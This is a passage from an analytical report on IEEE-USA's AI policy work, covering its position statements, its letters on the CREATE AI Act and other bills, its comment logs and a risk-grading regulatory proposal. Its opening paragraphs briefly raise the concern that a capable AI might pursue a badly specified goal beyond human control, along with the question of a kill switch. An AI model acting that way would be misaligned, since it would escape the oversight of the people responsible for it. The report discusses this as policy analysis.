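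Only the 2017 InSight article, which was not a committee position, addresses the subject directly. It quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that people who feared malevolent AI were confusing recent advances in one part of the field with the "enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence".

Brooks's argument is a good reply to the fear of a machine becoming sentient and hostile, but a weaker reply to the concern that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways nobody intended, which requires neither sentience nor malice. The article came close to this concern when it described machines that learn and make "entirely independent decisions", and it raised but did not answer the question of whether humans would have a "kill switch" to disable them.

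In September 2026, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that lawmakers of both parties were proposing AI policies amid growing concern about developers losing control of their most advanced models. IEEE-USA's 2025 agenda does not cover loss of control, and its 2023 position predates the debate.

### The case for and against broad principles

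There are good reasons to keep a position statement general. It has to last about three years in a field that changes within months, and IEEE presents it as a consensus of a very large membership. It also has to support letters on bills not yet written. In its 2023 statement, for example, IEEE-USA asked for accountability in government purchasing of AI, and six months later it supported a draft Senate bill on that subject. Detailed procurement rules in the statement might have conflicted with the bill.

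The objection to the principles is that few people in Washington oppose AI that is safe, trustworthy and good for innovation. People there disagree about who pays for harm, which systems need approval and whether states may go further than Congress. The committee mostly asked others to find a balance on these questions.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has been more definite. It holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A legislator could start drafting from this position because it identifies the people, the systems and the standard. The position is debatable, and a society of licensed engineers has an obvious interest in licensing.

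The committee's reticence is easier to defend on liability than on testing. How to divide liability between a hospital and a software vendor is partly a political question, and engineers have no special authority to settle it. What counts as an adequate test, and what to do when none exists, is much closer to their expertise. The committee was specific about checking and correcting AI systems in 2021, so the vagueness of the 2023 text on testing is a weakness.

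## Letters, comments and publications addressed to government

On June 23, 2026, IEEE-USA (2026) wrote to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee asking it to pass the CREATE AI Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act. This is its latest letter on AI on record. The committee approved both bills two days later with no votes against.

Nils Smith, IEEE-USA's vice president for government relations, signed the letter, which does not mention the AI Policy Committee. Two longer publications, from 2022 and 2023, name the committee's officers and are the clearest links between the committee and IEEE-USA's federal work.

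### The bills of June 2026

The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. Building and testing AI models takes chips and data that many universities and small companies cannot afford. The pilot provides datasets, cloud computing, software and places to test AI systems, according to MacKenzie's article *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, from an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

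IEEE-USA supported the bill mostly on economic grounds. In its letter, it said NAIRR would make American students and entrepreneurs more competitive and let public colleges offer hands-on training. It also pointed to China, whose national AI plan aims "to build first-mover advantage".

IEEE-USA wrote that it had "long supported" the proposal. It commented on the plans for NAIRR in June 2022, and its log for July 2023 includes a coalition letter in favor of authorizing NAIRR. In 2024 IEEE-USA held an online discussion of the bill with Katie Antypas of the National Science Foundation.

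The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) would pay for interdisciplinary fellowships, training and workshops on building and evaluating trustworthy AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would also draw up a national framework of the tasks and skills that AI work requires. The bill was introduced on June 18 (U.S. Congress, *Workforce for AI Trust Act*, 2026), and IEEE-USA endorsed it within five days. It could act that quickly because its adopted positions already covered the AI workforce.

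The House committee made two relevant changes to the workforce bill. One supports independent testing and evaluation of AI. The other adds research on how AI affects jobs, local economies and consumer costs, according to *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment* (Office of Rep. Emilia Sykes, 2026). IEEE-USA had favored independent checks and help for displaced workers in earlier documents, but its letter did not ask for either change.

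IEEE-USA also supported a third bill that the committee approved that day, a new Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893). It would have NIST help develop standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026) lists IEEE-USA among eleven supporters, along with Adobe and several unions and associations of writers and performers.

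The letter left out the AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill closest to the debate about the most advanced models. The bill would give a legal basis to the NIST center that measures the risks of such models. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 after amending it so that the center would also assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously.

The CREATE AI Act was still at an early stage as of September 2, 2026, when the committee vote was the last action listed in *US HB2385* (2025), the bill's record on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the Senate version, the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), in April.

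### Lobbying in 2025 and the disputes over AI law

In its 2025 agenda for Congress, IEEE-USA promised to support "coordinated federal policies" on safety, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It also wanted the government to use AI to become more efficient, "with appropriate accountability mechanisms", and AI developers and users to follow standards on privacy and ethics.

The agenda calls for effective federal regulation but does not specify whether federal law should override state law or whether the most advanced models need special rules. IEEE-USA kept the option of taking up other issues as they arose.

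Members lobbied for parts of this agenda on Capitol Hill during the annual Congressional Visits Day. One year's event drew 160 members from 32 states and 98 congressional districts, according to IEEE-USA InSight's *Artificial Intelligence* page. This spread matters because representatives have more reason to listen to a constituent than to a national association.

In 2025, the group of visitors in IEEE Spectrum's account discussed small-business research grants and visas for skilled immigrants as well as the CREATE AI Act. In a brief for the visits, IEEE-USA (2025) asked Congress to protect the budgets of five science and technology agencies. The brief listed AI research as one of seven priorities and gave no dollar figure for any of them.

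IEEE-USA's role in the larger disputes of 2025 and 2026 is less clear. In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan, which was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and remove burdensome rules. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the federal web page for the replies, provides 10,068 of them but does not list the senders, so it does not show whether IEEE-USA replied.

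*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a later bipartisan House plan to let federal law override state AI laws for three years. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a narrower bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. IEEE-USA could have cited the committee's 2023 position in support of audits, but its existing statements were ambiguous on state laws and would have given it little help in choosing a side.

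### The 2024 log

The eight AI entries in the IEEE-USA log for 2024 give a fuller picture of a single year.

| Date in 2024 | Subject | Recipient | Author according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Deepfakes: support for the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Representative Anna Eshoo | IEEE-USA |
| February 19 | Workforce: interest in joining discussions on AI skills | National AI Advisory Committee | IEEE-USA |
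| April 10 | A global agenda for AI research | US Agency for International Development (USAID) | IEEE |
| May 7 | Procurement: support for the draft PREPARED for AI Act | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 7 | Patents: who counts as the inventor when AI helped | US Patent and Trademark Office | Not stated |
| May 28 | Criminal justice: President Biden's executive order on AI | National Institute of Justice | IEEE-USA |
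| July 22 | Patents: how AI affects what counts as new | US Patent and Trademark Office | IEEE-USA |
| September 9 | Misuse of powerful AI models (NIST AI 800-1) | NIST | IEEE |

The patent entries fit the Intellectual Property Committee better than the AI committee. The July comments, for example, dealt with a question for patent specialists about "prior art", the existing public knowledge against which an examiner judges whether an invention is new. AI can generate huge numbers of descriptions of inventions, and if they all counted as prior art, they might block patents for human inventors.

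In the USAID comments, IEEE drew on a 2023 communiqué about generative AI from its standards arm. IEEE, not IEEE-USA, also submitted the comments on NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. That entry is the closest to today's debate about advanced AI.

The letters on deepfakes and procurement, the criminal justice comments and the workforce response all cover subjects on which the committee has positions, so it may well have helped with them.

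Authorship is just as mixed in other years. When NIST began work on a framework for managing AI risks, the IEEE Standards Association answered its request for information. In April 2022 the association and IEEE-USA commented jointly on the first draft. The log's coalition letters are even weaker evidence of the committee's views, because all of a coalition's members have to accept the wording. The 2024 letters were mostly requests for research funding and did not single out AI.

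### The July 2023 reply to the White House

Ed Palacio's July 2023 letter to the White House science office (IEEE-USA, 2023) is eleven pages long and consists mostly of numbered lists. Its strongest suggestions are often only one sentence long.

The reply proposes two kinds of disclosure. Consumers would learn what a system can do, where it falls short and how it may be biased. Developers and the organizations using their systems would also disclose algorithms, sources of training data and conflicts of interest, so that outsiders could scrutinize them. IEEE-USA called this second disclosure "mandatory" but listed it under "Voluntary Self-Regulation", so it is hard to tell how firmly it wanted a law.

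The next item on the list is registration and licensing for "certain high-risk AI systems", so that they meet specific standards before deployment. Licensing is much the stronger measure, because it lets the government keep a system off the market, whereas under registration it only learns that the system exists. IEEE-USA did not say which systems should need a license, which agency would issue it or what the standards would be.

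A footnote later in the reply defines "critical decisions" as those with legal or similarly significant effects on people's access to things like jobs, housing, health care and education. IEEE-USA used the definition only when discussing government purchasing, but it would also have been a reasonable starting point for a licensing rule.

Licensing also conflicts with the reply's concern about competition. IEEE-USA wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, closer scrutiny of mergers and easier ways for people to move their data between services. It warned that the owners of large models might propose regulations that suited themselves and burdened new entrants. Licensing could have that effect, because large companies can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than startups can. Limiting licenses to a small number of dangerous uses would reduce the problem, but IEEE-USA did not connect licensing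 with competition.

The advice on procurement is far more practical. IEEE-USA said federal purchasing rules for information technology had not caught up with AI, and proposed changes for each stage of a purchase:

- Before buying, an agency would define its problem with help from outside experts and the public. It could try out new purchasing rules in a test environment, using P3119, an IEEE standard on AI procurement then in development.
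- During the purchase, the agency would examine how well the vendor governs its own AI work. The contract would require monitoring, prompt redress when something goes wrong and the agency's approval before any new version of the system goes into use.
- Afterwards, the agency, the vendor and outside auditors would watch for misuse and unintended effects. Independent audits could take place every year under confidentiality agreements.

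Requiring approval of new versions is the most demanding of these ideas. Suppose an agency tests a program that screens benefit claims, and the vendor updates the model a month later. The test results may no longer apply, and claimants could lose money because of an error nobody checked for. But if every small update needs approval, the agency may wait longer for security fixes. A workable contract would probably have to separate urgent repairs from changes in how the system makes decisions.

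The procurement passage relies on an IEEE standard, and elsewhere the reply cites an IEEE program that certifies the ethics of AI systems. IEEE had an interest in the government adopting both, though this does not make the advice wrong.

The reply ends with a much more urgent passage on large language models. IEEE-USA wrote that many users did not understand that the models' answers were "not founded on reason or facts", and that criminals were already using the tools for scams. It called for significant monitoring and enforcement, including under existing consumer protection, competition and privacy law. It supported letting private parties sue because regulators had limited resources.

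The White House reply cites the AI committee's November 2021 privacy statement and a 2022 publication that two past and present committee officers helped write, but it does not name the committee. It is still unclear who wrote the reply.

### Two publications with names on them

The firmest evidence of the committee's involvement in federal policy work is the 2022 publication *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*, by Matthews, Hedin and Canellas. It surveys the kinds of evidence that can show whether an AI system deserves trust. Its title page credits the AI Policy Committee and the law committee of IEEE's ethics program, the Global Initiative. Erica Wissolik, an IEEE-USA staff member, submitted it to the National AI Advisory Committee for a public meeting in October 2022.

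The title page lists Jeanna Matthews as co-chair and Marc Canellas as former chair, so Canellas had already led the committee by the fall of 2022.

In August 2023 IEEE-USA released a second publication, *How Should We Regulate AI?*. Its product page, IEEE-USA's *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023), names Matthews, this time as the committee's vice chair, and Wissolik, but does not label either as the author. Wissolik is listed with a phone number and email address, which suggests a staff contact, so Matthews was probably an author, possibly with others' help. The two publications also open with almost the same sentence, about automated decisions that affect "the lives, liberty, and well-being of individuals".

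The 2023 publication proposes borrowing a method from IEEE 1012, an established engineering standard for verification and validation. The standard grades risk by how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how likely the failure is. Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, a machine-made summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, explains that policymakers could adapt this method and attach legal requirements to each level of risk.

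A program that checks rental applicants against eviction records could confuse two people with the same name. This failure is serious because an innocent applicant may be refused a home, and it is fairly likely if the program matches records by name alone. A regulator would therefore place the program at a high level and might require an independent team to test it before any landlord could use it.

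If the developer adds dates of birth and shows that false matches have become rare, the regulator might accept lighter checks, because mistakes are less likely even though their consequences are the same. A program that only sorts a landlord's photographs could stay at the lowest level even if it often made mistakes, because they would do little harm.

This approach lets a regulator focus on dangerous uses without burdening harmless ones. The standard also applies throughout a system's life, so a rule based on it could require a new assessment when the developer changes the software or a customer uses it for a new purpose.

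The method is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The developer of a chatbot cannot list everything people will do with it, and past error rates are a poor guide to how often people will deliberately misuse it. Developers also have an incentive to rate failures as unlikely. Independent review, which IEEE 1012 emphasizes, helps counter that incentive but does not supply the missing data. Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, which is a political as well as a technical decision.

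Even so, the grid provides a way to decide which systems need binding rules, which the committee's position statement of November 2023 left open. IEEE-USA cited the publication in a footnote to that statement. In the publication's opening paragraph, IEEE-USA also went beyond the statement by acknowledging growing concern about "existential risks to humanity".

### Evidence of influence

The clearest official recognition of IEEE-USA's endorsements is on the House Science Committee's website. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists IEEE-USA, the AI organization SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, as endorsers. Its *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists only IEEE-USA and SeedAI.

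The CREATE AI Act would very likely have cleared the House committee in 2026 without IEEE-USA's support. The bill had 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans, and IEEE-USA's letter arrived only two days before the committee's 29–0 vote. The committee had also approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that version did not become law.

The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the workforce bill in 2024, as reported in its *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. Google and Carnegie Mellon University were among that version's supporters, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *HR 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act*.

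IEEE-USA's support may matter more in the next stages, when party leaders choose which bills get floor time. Members in 98 districts could help with that. But by June 2026, IEEE-USA had backed NAIRR for four years and Congress had still not made it permanent.

There is even less sign of influence on regulation. Three years after IEEE-USA raised licensing with the White House, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. At least three of the 2024 comments responded to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

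NIST's website hosts *Trustworthy Evidence* because IEEE-USA submitted it for a public meeting, so the posting does not show that NIST agrees with it. A rule or amendment that adopted the committee's wording and credited the committee would be better evidence. The workforce bill's amendment on independent testing comes closest in substance, but Foushee, who proposed it, did not credit IEEE-USA with the idea when announcing it.
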